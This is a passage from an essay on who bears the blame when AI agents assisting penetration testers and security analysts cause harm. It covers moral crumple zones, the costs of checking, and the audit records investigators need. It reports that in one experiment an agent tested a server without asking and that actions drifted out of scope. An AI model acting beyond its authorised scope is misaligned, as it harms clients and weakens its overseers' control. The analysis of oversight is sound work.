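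The last-chance argument depends on the check being possible, not too burdensome, and expected. In the example, the check was clearly possible because the tester had the list. It would not have been possible if an agent had tested the server without asking, as participant A14's agent did in the penetration-testing experiment. Yu and colleagues point out that a single instruction can set off a series of actions against several targets, making them all hard to monitor.

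Looking up one address is also quick, but supervising an agent closely may be impractical. That experiment produced 106,593 log entries, or roughly one every five seconds for each tester over eight hours. Many were surely trivial, but a tester who tried to read them all as they appeared could have done nothing else.

It is harder to judge whether anyone expected the check. The contract formally required it, because the tester had to stay within the scope. But if the firm had sold the retailer a test priced for an agent's speed, with no time for review, it might not have expected the check in practice. In the experiment, the extra model fees were only about 5% of what the testers were paid. An employer could easily budget for the fees and forget the time needed to check the agent's work.

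When unchecked advice causes harm, the person who followed it can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2016 conference paper and a 2019 journal article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators although an indicator light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

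Her argument fits the agent cases better than the chat example. A tester whose agent moves into a forbidden network between checks of the screen has much less control than one who types in a command, but would still be the obvious person to blame. A SOC analyst who has eight minutes for each alert and accepts a wrong all-clear may be in a similar position.

The usual objection to sharing the blame is that it makes everyone less careful. SOC practitioners gave this some support by suggesting that analysts feel less accountable for decisions they share with a machine. A tester who expects the firm's insurer to pay has less reason to open the list.

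How much sharing blame discourages checking depends on the check. Suppose one in 200 suggestions like this one leads to a £60,000 outage. A check that always catches the problem then prevents an average loss of £300. Looking up the address uses about 50p of the tester's time, so even a tester who expected to bear only 1% of the loss would save £3 on average by looking. But if the check took two hours and cost £120, the tester would have to expect to bear at least 40% of the loss to make it worthwhile. Sharing blame therefore discourages slow checks most, and testers can seldom do those anyway unless the employer pays for the time.

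More than one party can also be fully to blame for the same harm. The court in *Johnson v. Dunn* gave all three lawyers the same sanctions, and none got a lighter one because the others were also at fault. The tester could answer fully for not opening the list, and the firm could answer fully for letting a test run with no block on unlisted addresses. Each would then have a reason to fix the part they control. Compensation works differently because the delivery company can recover its loss only once. A court can still make one party pay the full amount, and that party can then claim contributions from the others.

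### Records of who decided what

None of this can work unless an investigator can find out what happened. For the crashed server, that would require several kinds of records.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What could the tester touch? | The address list in force that day, and who approved each change to it |
| What did the model suggest, and on what information? | The whole conversation, with the model's version |
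| What did the tester see before deciding? | A screen recording, or the exact text of the approval request |
| What ran? | Each command with its time, target and output, in a log that neither tester nor agent can edit |
| Did anybody check? | A short note of what the tester compared with what |
| What did the firm make possible? | The time it allowed for review, and the technical limits it set |

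Asking the model afterwards why it suggested the server is no substitute, because it would generate a new explanation that might sound convincing without accurately describing how it produced the first answer.

Yu and colleagues kept far more records than most firms would. For the 20 testers with an agent, they had screen recordings, 277 session traces and 2,250 other files, an average of about 14 traces and 112 files per tester. Reviewers still had to piece the evidence together because nothing linked the files to particular claims.

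Finding out who made a decision can be harder still. When two experts labelled the purpose of each of the testers' 1,131 interventions, their agreement was high, at 0.889 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was lower, at 0.709, on whether the agent then changed course. A third expert helped settle the disagreements. These specialists had time and full access, and labelling what testers did is easier than establishing what testers had understood. A log can record that A03 picked an out-of-scope option from the menu, but not whether A03 noticed it was out of scope.

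Yu and colleagues recommend linking each finding to its evidence. This would help reviewers, but they could still miss the crashed server, because the command that crashed it may have produced no finding. An investigator needs a record that links each command to the instruction or approval behind it and to the scope entry that allowed it. A command with no scope entry would then be easy to spot, ideally before it ran.

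CREST's principles call for AI use to be traceable and reviewable but leave the details to each firm. Fuller records also create a risk, since they may contain the client's passwords and personal data. Firms have to restrict who can read them and agree with the client how long to keep them.

Automatic logs can also make the tester look more to blame than they were. The logs record the tester's commands and clicks, but not a manager's decision to halve the time for review or put off installing a gateway. An investigator who has only the logs will quickly find the tester's mistake but may never learn about the manager's. The firm should record those decisions, with the names of the people who made them, and keep them with the logs.
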